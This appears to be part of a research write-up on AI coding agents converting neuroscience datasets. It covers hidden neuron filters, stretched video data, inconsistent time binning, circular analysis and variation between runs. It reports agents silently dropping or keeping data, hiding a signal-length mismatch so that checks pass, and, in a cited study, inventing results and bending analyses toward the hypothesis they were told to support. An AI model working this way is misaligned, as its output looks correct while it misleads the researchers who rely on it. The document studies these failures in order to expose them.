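Agents have fewer chances to fail on some datasets. Of the 11 original passes, 7 came from the 12 runs on the two datasets with a single variable to decode, and 4 came from the 36 runs on the other six. Each agent passed about three-quarters of the individual checks.

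Developing the prompt on a dataset did not help the agents much with that dataset either. Zhang and Branson worked on the prompt mostly with the virtual-corridor data, yet no run on that data passed, with the old models or the new ones.

### Why a good outcome can hide a bad conversion

At least one of the 11 passing runs contains a serious error. In the recordings from developing mice, the camera sometimes dropped frames. Claude Code's second run stretched the remaining frames evenly across the session, so after a dropped frame the movement data no longer lined up with the neural data. The human grade for that decision was "incorrect", but the run still passed, and its decoder was 29% more accurate than the reference.

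A mistake can also raise the decoder's accuracy. In one run on the Allen Institute data, Claude Code averaged neural activity over 750-millisecond bins, which removed much of the timing information. The decoder then beat the reference on four of the five variables, and it passed this part of the test because the test sets only a minimum accuracy. The warning sign was that each trial had only 4% as many time bins as in the reference.

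Other mistakes leave the decoder's accuracy unchanged. If a script swaps the "left" and "right" labels on all choices, the decoder learns the swapped labels just as well. The agents also relied on accuracy to check their work, because their instructions described high accuracy as a sign of a correct conversion and told them to look for bugs when it was low.

Outcome checks can also raise false alarms. All three Codex runs on the developing mice gave one input variable in seconds, while the reference used minutes, so the values differ by a factor of 60. This looks like an error in an automatic comparison, but the instructions did not specify a unit, and the choice does not affect the decoding.

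Missing data caused a similar disagreement in the two licking datasets. The reference solution puts missing or invalid values, such as those from camera tracking errors, into an extra category, while the agents ignored them or left out the affected trials. All 12 runs therefore failed the check on the number of categories, although Zhang and Branson regard this as a difference in decision rather than a technical failure. Neither disagreement seems to have lowered the total of 11, which includes runs of both kinds.

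The researchers had to drop two comparisons. The recordings from developing mice have no trials, so each agent had to create some. All six original runs ended up with half as many trials as the reference and twice as many time bins in each trial. The agents' choices were consistent with the decoding analysis in the original paper, so marking them as failures would have made no sense. A person had to recognise this, because the automatic comparison shows only that the numbers differ.

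The checks are still useful for finding gross omissions. They flagged runs that missed most of a dataset's sessions or threw away most of its neurons. Someone reusing data from a published paper can often make the same comparison, because papers usually report the number of animals and sessions.

### What kinds of mistake agents make

Zhang and Branson sorted the mistakes into five main categories, with a sixth for anything that did not fit. For each category, the last column of the table gives a decision from the invented session that could lead to that kind of mistake.

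| Category | What goes wrong | Where it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The agent keeps or removes trials, units or sessions without a good or consistent reason | Which of the 900 units to keep |
| Time resolution | It chooses an unsuitable bin width or sampling rate, or combines signals with different rates badly | How to put wheel speed on the same grid as the spikes |
| Processing | It finds the right data but uses a wrong or poor procedure to derive what it needs | How to turn wheel position into speed |
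| Assumption | It believes something false about the data and does not check | Which number in the trial table means "left" |
| Variable name | A confusing name leads it to a false assumption | What a column called `response_time` measures |
| Miscellaneous | Anything else | |

The categories overlap. A misleading variable name is a special case of a false assumption, and the researchers put one of their own examples under both headings. In principle, though, a reader who knows a better procedure can spot a processing mistake in the code itself, but a false assumption can produce clean code that does what the agent intended. To find that kind of error, the reader has to check the documentation or the raw data.

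Most of the mistakes came from scientific interpretation or from decisions about processing, such as which data to include or what an ambiguous variable meant. Few were failures to carry out the work. Zhang and Branson found the agents highly attentive to detail, but less likely than an experienced researcher to write code that guards against surprises or to check an assumption against a second source.

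Agents have been getting better at running analyses for some time. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests them on replicating studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Four of its five error categories cover failures to start, load the data, produce the required output or finish in time. The fifth covers code that carries out a different procedure from the intended one. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 made nearly 80% fewer errors in total than those using the older GPT-4o, largely because they had fewer problems with set-up and data handling.

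That is real progress, but it mostly removes errors that a user would notice anyway. A researcher whose agent has stopped crashing might reasonably trust it more, but the mistakes in the neuroscience study all occurred in runs that finished.

### Standard formats and official software

Zhang and Branson saw no clear pattern of agents doing better on data in a standard format or on data curated by a large organisation. The outcome checks don't show one either. In the original 24 runs, the four datasets with a standard access library produced 4 passes, and the four in a lab's own format produced 7. That doesn't show that labs' own formats are better, because all 7 passes came from the two datasets with only one variable to decode.

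One possible explanation is that the agents lost the benefit of the curation. They often read the underlying files directly instead of using the official software, even though it was already installed.

The researchers tested this with the newer models on those four datasets by changing the prompt to require the official library, supplying its documentation and prohibiting the usual ways around it. Of 48 runs, 47 loaded the data through the library, although one of those also included fallback code that read some tables directly. In the remaining run, the agent could not find the full table of trials through the IBL's software and stopped without a solution. Requiring the library made no significant difference to the outcome checks or to the grades for individual decisions.

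With only four datasets, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits the kinds of mistake the agents made. Even if an official library reliably returns the right table, the agent still has to decide which trials to include or how wide to make the time bins.

### Newer models, prompts and harnesses

The researchers also varied the model, the prompt and the harness, which is the program that passes the model's actions to the computer and returns the results. The study covers about 475 runs in total. People graded only the original 48. Two AI reviewers with access to the reference solutions graded the rest, and a decision counted as a mistake only if both flagged it. This rule is more lenient than relying on one person's judgement, so the AI-graded scores are not directly comparable with the 15% and 11% above.

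Zhang and Branson conclude that all three factors can improve performance but that no configuration they tested eliminated end-to-end failures.

They compared the long prompt with one of about 1,500 words, which still described the task and the required format but left out the 14 steps and the template for notes. With the short prompt, the median Codex run with GPT-5.4 fell from 62 minutes to 25, and the median Claude Code run fell from 12 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 5.5 million.

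They also revised the prompt's wording. The first version included the instruction that processing "must match what's described in the reference paper and code". But a paper may select neurons for one particular analysis, while a conversion meant for general use should keep them all. In all three of its original runs on the virtual-corridor data, Codex filtered the neurons using criteria like those in the paper. Human graders marked every one of these decisions as a mistake, although Codex was arguably following the prompt.

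The revised prompt instructs agents to match the paper "when applicable" but allows decisions that differ from the expert's if they are equally well justified. It also defines some variables more explicitly, for example by listing the categories for missing values. The definitions changed substantially for five of the eight datasets.

The comparison harness was Terminus, a simple program that lets a model type commands into a terminal. A harness can introduce failures of its own. Zhang and Branson had to stop five Terminus runs with GPT-5.4 after long unproductive stretches. Some had gone more than a thousand turns without issuing a command or had left the terminal waiting for input, and another had spent hours on a single slow command. These failures waste time and money, but they are easy to notice.

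Claude Opus 5 with the revised prompt had a mean process score of 91%, meaning the AI reviewers accepted 91% of the decisions in an average run and rejected about two per run as mistakes. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed every outcome check in 7 of 24 runs, and GPT-5.6 in Codex in 4 of 24. The total, 11 of 48, was the same as before.

Much changed despite the identical total. Opus 5's data met the bar for decoder accuracy in 75 of 93 cases, compared with 53 for Opus 4.6. Nearly all the gain came from the IBL data and the virtual-reality data from the hippocampus. The researchers had substantially clarified the definitions for five datasets, including the hippocampus dataset, so better instructions may explain some of the improvement. GPT-5.6's data met the bar in 49 cases, down from 57 for GPT-5.4.

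After the upgrade, some mistakes disappeared in one agent and appeared in the other. On the virtual-corridor data, GPT-5.6 kept all the neurons that its predecessor had discarded, but two of the three Opus 5 runs removed about 96% of them. On the IBL data, Opus 4.6 had included about seven or eight times as many units as the reference. Opus 5 did not repeat this, but two of the three GPT-5.6 runs did something similar. A lab that had learned from experience which agent to trust with which dataset would have had to relearn this after the upgrade.

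The total also depends heavily on one debatable check. All six of the newer agents' runs on the enclosure data failed only because they had too few time bins per trial, from a third of the reference's number down to about 4%. Their decoders were more accurate than the reference. If coarser bins are defensible there, the newer agents passed 17 runs and the older ones 14. The widest bins are hard to defend, but a human grader might well rate the narrower ones "ok".

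One Opus 5 run never delivered a dataset. Its script worked on the sample, but the full conversion stopped when a consistency check the agent had written found a mismatch. The agent worked out what was wrong, then ended the session without fixing it. This is a total failure under the outcome checks, though a researcher might well prefer no dataset to a finished one with the same mismatch.

The newest models in the study are Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Zhang and Branson have not tested Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, or any of Google's models, including Gemini 4. These may well do better, but they might not improve on every dataset, since the change from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to their successors did not.

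## Filters that silently remove or keep data

Every analysis leaves some data out, and usually it should. Quality control cut the invented session from 900 units to 110, as any neuroscientist would expect. A hidden filter, by contrast, is a rule in the code that excludes neurons, trials or sessions when the user neither asked for it nor knows about it. It is hard to notice because the file still opens, the format check still passes and the decoder still trains on the smaller dataset.

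Whether a filter is justified depends largely on what it selects for. The IBL's quality tests use only the timing and size of a unit's spikes, so they would keep the same units even if someone shuffled the trials' "left" and "right" labels. A rule that keeps neurons because they respond more to one picture than to another depends on the trial labels. Researchers often need such a rule for one analysis, but it does not belong in a dataset that other people will use for other questions.

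Some agents remove too much data because they take a rule that a paper used for one analysis and apply it to the whole dataset. Others keep bad data because they skip necessary quality control. Zhang and Branson found examples of both.

### Three runs, three sets of neurons

The clearest case is the data from *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025). The study recorded the visual cortex of 19 mice as they ran through virtual corridors with pictures, such as leaves or circles, on the walls. Some mice received water in one of the corridors and others never did. Most changes in the cortex were similar in both groups, which suggests that seeing the pictures was enough to cause them.

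To find neurons that distinguish two corridors, the team used a selectivity index:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's mean activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron with means of 1.3 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 has a d′ of 0.3. The team counted neurons with a d′ of at least 0.3 in either direction to map where selective neurons were. They took the 5% of neurons most selective for each familiar corridor to test whether the cortex responded to a new picture as it did to a familiar one. They also compared trials with a late reward cue to trials with an early one, again with a threshold of 0.3, to find neurons active in anticipation of water.

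None of these rules was meant to define the dataset. Zhang and Branson's reference solution therefore does not select neurons by response, and has about 4.1 million of them. Claude Code did not select neurons either, but all three Codex runs did, each in a different way. The table shows the six older-model runs, with balanced accuracy for two of the four variables the decoder had to predict. Chance is 25% for both.

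| Run | How it chose neurons | Neurons, relative to reference | Human grade | Position in corridor | Picture on the walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | No selection by response | 100% | | 31% | 66% |
| Claude Code 1 | Kept all | 114% | ok | 28% | 47% |
| Claude Code 2 | Kept all | 100% | match | 29% | 39% |
| Claude Code 3 | Kept all | 114% | ok | 32% | 43% |
| Codex 1 | Visual areas only; responsive to the corridors and selective | 7.4% | concerning | 33% | 41% |
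| Codex 2 | Rewarded against unrewarded corridor, plus reward prediction | 8.7% | concerning | 29% | 45% |
| Codex 3 | Selective for a picture; nothing from primary or lateral visual cortex | 2.5% | incorrect | 64% | 80% |

The third Codex run has an average of about 1,150 neurons per session, compared with about 46,000 in the reference. It also left out all of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see.

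Zhang and Branson print the code of one filter. They label it as the second run's, but it drops V1 and the lateral areas, which is how they describe the third. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
medial   = medial neurons with picture d' in the top 5% or bottom 5%
anterior = anterior neurons with reward d' >= 0.3 and picture d' >= 0
keep     = medial or anterior
```

The code does what the agent intended and uses thresholds similar to those in the original paper, but it would ruin several of the paper's comparisons.

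One of their main findings was that more neurons in the medial areas became selective after the mice had seen the pictures for some weeks. Suppose a recording contains 10,000 medial neurons, and the number with a d′ of at least 0.3 in either direction rises from 500 to 1,500. The correct result is an increase from 5% to 15%, but the filter keeps the 1,000 neurons with the most extreme d′ values both times. Counting the neurons in the converted file would therefore show no change, while reapplying the 0.3 threshold would show a jump from 50% to 100%.

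The problem is worse in the anterior areas. Judging by its variable names, the full code selects anterior neurons only if a session has rewarded trials, so it would remove all anterior neurons from mice that never received water. The original team reported a reward-prediction signal in the anterior areas of the rewarded mice only. A researcher trying to confirm this with the filtered data would have anterior neurons only from rewarded mice, so the signal could appear only in those mice even if the finding were false.

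The loss of V1 and the lateral areas also made a third result impossible to test. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues found that many neurons in these areas responded to a new picture and far fewer did after another week of training, a sign that these areas respond to novelty.

The prompt's instruction to match the paper only partly excuses Codex. The prompt also asked for a dataset that preserved all relevant information from the source, and Claude Code kept every neuron under the same instructions. Agents had to write down their rules for selecting neurons, and the converted file lists brain regions, so a user who read the notes or looked for V1 in that list might have found the problem. A user who only looked at the decoder's accuracy would probably have chosen the worst conversion of the six.

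### Circular analysis

The third Codex run also beat the reference on running speed (44% against 36%) and roughly matched it on licking. One reason to distrust such scores is circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means choosing part of the data because it shows an effect and then using the same data to measure that effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that this distorts the statistical test.

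The distortion can be large. Suppose 1,000 neurons carry no information about the picture. On each of ten trials, every neuron is active or silent at random, and an analyst reads activity as "leaf" and silence as "circle". The chance that a neuron's activity matches the picture on at least nine of the ten trials is 11 in 1,024, so about 11 neurons will do so by luck. If the analyst keeps only those 11, the reported accuracy will be 91%, but their accuracy on new trials would be 50%.

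Holding back trials for testing does not help if the analyst has already used them to select neurons. If the analyst picks the 11 neurons using all ten trials, trains a decoder on five and tests it on the other five, each neuron will still be right about 91% of the time in the test.

The standard source on the problem in neuroscience is the work of Kriegeskorte and colleagues. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of human memory, cites this work in explaining its precautions. The study analysed the whole brain rather than only the connections among the regions with the strongest activity. Most of the strongly active regions hardly appeared in the networks it found, so selecting regions by activity would have given a very different answer.

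People often double dip without meaning to. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between looking at the data and testing them, until they lose track of which came first. An agent can repeat this cycle in an hour. Zhang and Branson prompted agents to treat low accuracy as a possible sign of a bug. The published examples do not show whether any agent chose its filter because it raised the score.

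To guard against circularity, the original team chose neurons on one set of trials and measured on another when they studied how the cortex represented familiar pictures. For the reward-prediction signal, they divided the trials into ten parts, chose neurons using nine, measured on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. An agent that copies only the threshold lacks this safeguard. Zhang and Branson's decoder tests on a random 30% of the trials, but it picks them after the conversion, so they can include trials that the agent used to choose neurons.

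However, luck probably explains only a little of the third run's high scores. These sessions have about 420 trials on average. In an idealised session with 200 independent trials in each corridor, the d′ of a neuron with no preference has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so only about 3 in 1,000 such neurons would reach 0.3 in either direction. Most of the selected neurons probably do respond to the pictures. Even so, the score doesn't support the claim that "the visual cortex identifies the picture with 80% accuracy", because that claim is about tens of thousands of neurons per mouse and the run measured a small group chosen for being good at identifying the picture.

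The filter is not the whole explanation either, since the other two Codex runs also selected neurons and scored far lower. The newer Opus 5 runs give a closer comparison. Two of them kept only 4.3% of the neurons, about 2,000 per session, while the third kept the same number as the reference:

| | Position | Picture | Licking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 31% | 66% | 85% |
| Opus 5, all neurons | 71% | 72% | 85% |
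| Opus 5, 4.3% of neurons | 89% and 90% | 86% and 88% | 78% and 76% |

Something else in Opus 5's processing more than doubled the accuracy for position without removing any neurons. The two filtered runs did even better on position and picture but worse on licking, where both failed the accuracy check. One would expect this pattern if the filter favoured neurons that respond to the corridor over neurons that reflect what the mouse does. Measuring the filter's own effect would require running the same conversion with and without it.

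### Units that should have gone

The opposite mistake occurred in the IBL data. The reference has 72,417 units from 441 sessions, or about 164 per session. The three Claude Code runs with Opus 4.6 had 7.4, 6.7 and 8.2 times as many. GPT-5.6 had 8.3 times as many in two of its three runs and almost exactly the right number in the third.

Zhang and Branson do not name the criterion that these runs missed, but it was probably the IBL's quality control. That step cut the number of units in the brain-wide map by a factor of 8.2, which is almost the same ratio as in the runs with the largest excess. The runs with the two lower figures also lost 11% and 24% of the sessions, and their excess per session was at least as large.

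The agents' prompt included an instruction to consider whether electrophysiology data needed filtering by quality. Comparing their results with published numbers could even have reassured them, because the two GPT-5.6 runs contain about 600,000 units each, close to the 621,733 "neurons" in the abstract of the brain-wide map.

The decoder did worse with the extra units. The Opus 4.6 runs scored 56% or 57% on the mouse's choice, compared with 61% for the reference and 50% for chance. GPT-5.6 scored 56% in both runs with the extra units and 62% in the run without them. Other choices also differed between these runs, but the drop is plausible because the ten numbers that represent each session in the decoder probably contain more noise when there are eight times as many units, most of them poorly isolated.

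Low accuracy could therefore have served as a warning, but the prompt set the threshold too high. It told agents that accuracy below 1.5 times chance, or 75% for a choice between left and right, might mean a bug. Accuracy on the experts' conversion is well below that. An agent that took the rule literally would have searched for a bug in a correct dataset, and if it had learned to ignore the rule, it would have missed the real problem.

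Keeping poorly isolated units can be reasonable when the goal is only to predict behaviour, but it is much more damaging to claims about single neurons. Suppose one neuron fires only before left turns and its neighbour only before right turns. If the spike sorter merges them, the resulting unit fires before both, and a researcher who takes it for one neuron will wrongly conclude that the cell signals movement in general. Percentages such as "30% of neurons in this area respond to the stimulus" also change, because most of the units in the denominator are not single neurons.

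When an agent's quality control differs from the reference, it is not always clear which is right. In the data from mice that lick left or right in two contexts, seven runs across three models each kept every session and ended up with about 26% more units than the reference. The agents may all have missed the same filter, or the reference may be stricter than necessary.

### Missing sessions, animals and trials

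That two-context dataset also had the largest loss of sessions. The reference has 44 sessions from 14 mice, but one of the three GPT-5.4 runs kept only 12 sessions from 7 mice. Among the newer models, the same happened in one of three Opus 5 runs and in all three GPT-5.6 runs. These five runs kept about 27% of both the sessions and the units.

Zhang and Branson give no reason for the loss. A random error is unlikely, since runs with three different models all ended up with exactly 12 sessions and 7 mice. The runs may all have used the same subset, perhaps one that is separated from the rest of the data in the files or the paper.

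Decoder accuracy did not reliably reveal the missing sessions. The GPT-5.4 run and the Opus 5 run that lost 32 sessions both still met the accuracy threshold on five of six variables. GPT-5.6 scored lower, but its scores varied between runs that had lost the same number of sessions. The decoder trains and tests only on trials from the sessions it receives, so it can score well on 12 sessions even when the other 32 are missing.

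Losing half the mice weakens a scientific claim more than it might seem from the 3,000 or so trials that remain. Trials from the same mouse resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence about mice in general. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

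Suppose a decoder is 6 percentage points more accurate in one context than in the other, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across mice. The test statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error:

t = 6 / (10 / √n)

With 14 mice, t is 2.2, just above the 2.16 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 7 mice, t falls to 1.6 and the threshold rises to 2.45, so the same effect is no longer significant. A researcher who treated the trials as independent might not notice, because thousands of trials can make even a small difference look significant.

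This example assumes that the missing mice are like the others. If the 12 sessions come from a distinct part of the experiment, the result would describe only the mice in that part, so it could be wrong as well as uncertain.

Trials can disappear in the same way. In the data from mice that lick left or right from memory, the first GPT-5.4 run kept all 173 sessions and every neuron, but only 57% of the 90,860 trials. Its decoder predicted the outcome of a trial with 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for the reference. Zhang and Branson do not say which rule removed the trials, and the rule matters more for a scientific claim than the number of trials removed. Losing trials at random mostly makes estimates noisier. But if a rule mainly removes trials on which the mouse licked too early or made a mistake, the mice look more patient and accurate than they were, and few error trials are left for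 studying how the brain produces errors.

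## Preprocessing that changes from one run to the next

An agent can keep every neuron and every trial and still get the numbers wrong. Between loading the signals and analysing them comes preprocessing, which includes putting signals on one clock, choosing time bins and removing artefacts. It can be inconsistent in three ways:

- Between runs: the same agent gets the same data and instructions twice and processes the data differently.
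- Between sessions: one script treats some sessions differently from others, so a comparison of those sessions partly measures the script.
- Between code and stated method: the paper, the dataset's documentation or the agent's own notes describe one procedure, and the code carries out another.

Zhang and Branson publish code from three datasets whose preprocessing differed between their original runs. Some of the differences hardly matter, but others could make a neuron that predicts a movement look like one that reacts to it.

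### Four answers about time

In the Allen Institute's visual task, a picture appears for 250 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for 500. Some sessions were recorded with a microscope that takes about 31 frames per second, and others with one that takes about 11. The released files already contain dF/F at each microscope's own frame rate, and the reference solution keeps that rate. The six original runs used four different time resolutions. The table gives the decoder's balanced accuracy for two of the five variables (chance is 20% for running speed and 6% for the picture).

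| Run | Time resolution | How it got each value | Human grade | Running speed | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Microscope's own rate | Unchanged | | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Code 1 | Microscope's own rate | Unchanged | match | 29% | 38% |
| Claude Code 2 | 750 ms bins | Mean | incorrect | 43% | 45% |
| Claude Code 3 | 30 per second | Interpolation | ok | 25% | 15% |
| Codex 1 | 100 ms bins | Sum | concerning | 27% | 25% |
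| Codex 2 | 30 per second | Interpolation | ok | 24% | 19% |
| Codex 3 | 30 per second | Interpolation | ok | 24% | 19% |

The only run with an "incorrect" grade had the most accurate decoder. One likely reason is that averaging reduces noise. A 750-millisecond bin holds about 23 frames from the faster microscope, and if the noise in each frame is independent, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √23, or nearly five. Other choices must have mattered too, since Claude Code's first run left the traces unchanged, as the reference does, and still scored lower.

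Averaging also removes the order of events. Suppose one neuron responds to a picture with a dF/F of 1.0 for 150 milliseconds and then drops to 0, while another stays at 0.2 for the full 750 milliseconds until the next picture. Both average 0.2, so a researcher studying how long neurons respond would find no difference between them.

The agent used 750-millisecond averages because, according to a comment in its script, that is the duration of one picture plus one grey screen. One value per picture is sensible if the only question is which picture the mouse saw. But researchers can't recover the original traces from the averages, and if they had the traces, they could compute the averages themselves in a few lines of code.

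Codex's first run has a less obvious problem. It added up the values of all frames in each 100-millisecond bin. At 11 frames per second, there are eleven frames for every ten bins, so about once a second a bin gets two frames instead of one. A neuron with steady activity would appear to double its activity in that bin. Every neuron filmed in the same frames would appear to double at the same moment, so an analysis of which neurons fire together would show synchrony that the script had created. The effect is milder on the faster microscope, because most bins get three frames and an occasional one gets four.

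This run used traces of estimated neural events instead of dF/F. Analysts routinely add up spikes within a bin, which works when every bin covers the same amount of recorded time. These bins cover different amounts, and dividing each sum by the number of frames in its bin would have corrected for that.

The instructions partly caused the disagreement. They required time bins of the same size in all trials and sessions. Keeping each microscope's own rate gives bins of about 32 milliseconds in some sessions and 91 milliseconds in others, so the run that matched the experts broke this rule, while the three that interpolated to 30 values per second followed it. The prescribed format also has only one bin-width field for the whole dataset, so a conversion at the original rates gives the wrong width for one of the microscopes unless the agent adds a note elsewhere.

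The newer models agree much better on the Allen data. In all six of their runs, the number of time bins per trial was within 4% of the reference's, even though the revised prompt barely changed the definitions for this dataset. Their runs still vary on other datasets, most of all on the enclosure recordings. In the data from mice licking in two contexts, all three GPT-5.4 runs had as many bins as the reference, but one of the three GPT-5.6 runs had half the reference's number.

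### Missing video frames

For the developing mice, each microscope frame triggered one frame from a camera filming the animal, at 30 frames per second. From the video, the original lab calculated motion energy, which measures how much the mouse moved in each frame. Where the camera dropped frames, there are fewer motion values than neural ones. The dataset's documentation lists two files that can be used to find the gaps, one with the time of every video frame and one with the interval between frames.

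Claude Code's first run used the intervals. A normal interval is about 33 milliseconds, so an interval of 100 is three times as long as it should be and means that two frames are missing. The script moved all later samples along by two places, repeated this for every gap, and interpolated across the holes. All three Codex runs also placed the samples correctly. Claude Code's second and third runs did this instead (in simplified form):

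```
if the motion signal is as long as the neural signal:
    leave it alone
else:
    spread the motion samples evenly over the session
    interpolate to one value per neural frame
```

The difference in length was the most obvious sign that frames were missing. The stretch removed it, so any later check that the two signals have equal length would pass.

An invented recording shows the size of the error. Ten minutes at 30 frames per second gives 18,000 microscope frames. The camera loses 30 frames in a row exactly halfway through, leaving 17,970 samples. Stretching puts sample n at

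position = n × 18,000 / 17,970

The last sample before the gap, number 8,985, belongs at position 8,985 but lands at 9,000, which is 15 frames late. The next sample belongs at 9,016 but lands at about 9,001, which is 15 frames early. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames is half a second. The error shrinks steadily towards both ends of the recording and averages about a quarter of a second.

More generally, if k frames are lost in one gap a fraction f of the way through, samples just before the gap are about k × f frames late and those just after it about k × (1 − f) frames early. If the same 30 frames were lost a tenth of the way through, samples would be about 3 frames late just before the gap and 27 frames early just after it.

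Because the error changes direction, it is worse than a constant delay. Suppose a neuron always fires 200 milliseconds before the mouse moves. Just before a gap in the middle of the recording, movements appear half a second late in the stretched signal, so the neuron seems to fire 700 milliseconds before them. Just after the gap, movements appear half a second early, so the same neuron seems to fire 300 milliseconds after them, as if its role had changed partway through the session.

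The script also doesn't change sessions that have no missing frames, so their alignment is correct. If the camera failed more often with older mice, researchers studying development could mistake the difference in alignment for a difference in the brain.

The decoder's accuracy was a partial warning of the stretching. The decoder predicted motion energy with 46% or 47% accuracy in the three correctly aligned runs that have a score, and with 39% and 28% accuracy in the two stretched ones. All five runs used the same number of trials and time bins, but the stretch may not explain the whole gap, because losing only a few frames shifts samples by only a few frames. A user who had only the 39% run would have had no reason to expect 46%, since 39% is well above both chance (20%) and the accuracy on the experts' own conversion (30%).

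### Cleaning a tongue trace

The third dataset comes from mice that lick left or right from memory. Agents had to turn a video trace of the tongue's height into three categories (low, middle and high) in 50-millisecond bins. DeepLabCut, the tracking program, outputs a position for every frame, along with a likelihood that the position is right. When the tongue is inside the mouth, the position is noise and its likelihood is low. Sometimes the program also briefly tracks the wrong feature, and the tongue seems to jump at an impossible speed.

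The second and third Codex runs dealt with both problems by removing the impossible jumps and replacing positions whose likelihood was below 0.9 with the session's average. Both were graded "match". Claude Code's first two runs handled hidden frames but not jumps, and each got an "ok". Its third run accepted anything with a likelihood above 0.5 and took the nearest single sample for each bin, which the grader found concerning. Codex's first run did no cleaning and used the last raw sample in each bin, which the grader also found concerning.

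This time the worst processing did show up in the decoder's accuracy, which was 76% and 77% in the thoroughly cleaned runs and 45% in the uncleaned one, although that run had also lost 43% of the trials. But accuracy did not reflect smaller differences in cleaning, since one of the partly cleaned runs scored highest, at 79%.

Two preprocessed versions might each be usable alone but not together. When the tongue was hidden, Claude Code's first run replaced its position with the session's average, and its second run replaced it with zero. If the visible tongue ranges from 80 to 120 pixels, a hidden tongue is in the middle of that range in the first file and far below it in the second. A researcher who pooled the files would be mixing data in which the lowest values represent a visible tongue with data in which they represent a hidden one.

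The revised prompt removed this ambiguity by making "not visible" a separate category. In the six runs with newer models, the decoder's accuracy on tongue height ranged only from 61% to 66%, compared with 45% to 79% before. The models changed along with the prompt, so the clearer definition may not be the only reason the range narrowed.

### How often the runs disagreed

These cases are among the more dramatic ones. To measure variability across the whole study, Zhang and Branson compared the best and worst of each agent's three grades on each of the 206 graded questions. The grades differed by at least one step on more than 20% of questions, and by three steps on about 5%, or roughly ten questions per agent. A three-step difference can mean that one run matched the expert and another was plainly wrong. The agents got a few questions wrong in every run, but most mistakes appeared in some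 runs and not in others.

Some of the one-step differences may reflect inconsistent grading. The two human graders often disagreed, and comparing the best and worst of three grades exaggerates any inconsistency in one grader's judgement. Inconsistent grading is a poor explanation for three-step differences. Runs with equal grades can also have processed the data differently, as with the two treatments of a hidden tongue.

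Much of this variation arises because language models pick each word partly at random, so one run may open the documentation before writing any code and another may not. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on data analysis at four settings of "temperature", which controls this randomness, and found that results differed even between attempts with identical settings. Those models had no chance to run and revise their code, so agents may vary by a different amount. Software updates may also have added a little variation in the neuroscience study, because the versions of Claude Code and Codex were not fixed during the original runs.

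### Human analysts differ too

Neuroscientists who analyse the same recordings also get different answers. *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers*, published in The Transmitter, describes Brainhack, a hackathon held in March 2026 for about 40 researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon. Teams of two or three received the same Neuropixels recordings from three unnamed brain areas in 18 mice and answered four multiple-choice questions.

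One question was which area, if any, had the most sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity best known from the hippocampus. Of the 17 teams that answered, 12 reported no difference between the areas, but some of those 12 had found almost no ripples anywhere and others had found up to 10 per minute in every area. They would have contradicted each other if the question had been whether these areas produce ripples at all. Some teams counted any burst whose strength crossed a threshold, some also required a slower wave at the same time, and some partly judged the traces by eye.

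The teams split almost evenly across the available answers on two other questions: how often neurons fire together and which area's activity best predicts another's. They agreed much more about decoding. The organisers, who wrote the article, suggest that classification accuracy is a well-defined number that most approaches roughly converge on. If so, that is also why readers can infer so little about a team's method from its accuracy.

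The event probably overstates how much careful analysts differ, because the organisers made the questions vague on purpose and the teams had about two days. An earlier event, at the 2025 Bernstein Conference, also combined deliberately vague questions with little time. CON²PHYS's *Pilot studies* reports that around 80 participants worked on five questions for a day and reached very little consensus on any of them. The full project, CON²PHYS, gives participants 15 questions and expects them to spend 30 to 50 hours, which should show how much of the disagreement was due to haste. Its final deadline was 30 November 2026, and the organisers have not yet published the results.

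Better evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test the same nine hypotheses on the same scans. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose maps of brain activity were very similar at intermediate stages. But pooling the maps statistically showed significant agreement across teams about which regions were active, so the teams' yes-or-no answers had exaggerated their differences.

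### Many AI analysts, one dataset

The same experiment is much cheaper to run with agents. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran it almost 5,000 times, using four language models and three datasets from outside neuroscience. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold political views that fit their ideology better. They specified the quantity every analyst had to estimate, so the answers could not differ because analysts had measured different things.

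A separate AI auditor read each run's record and rejected 33% of the runs for problems such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Conclusions still varied widely among the remaining 3,303 runs. On the television question, analyses that passed the audit disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Bertran and colleagues traced this variation to ordinary choices, such as which other variables to adjust for and whether to pool several election years.

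They also changed the agent's instructions. Telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to look for supporting evidence made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor removed many of the worst runs, but some of the effect remained.

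With neutral instructions, the auditor still rejected 23% of runs, ranging from 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29% for two of the other models, so the rate of outright failure depends heavily on the model. When agents received the written method of one human team from an earlier study of the referee data, their estimates clustered around that team's. Much of the spread therefore comes from choices the instructions leave open, and a fuller description can remove it, as the "not visible" category seems to have done for the tongue.

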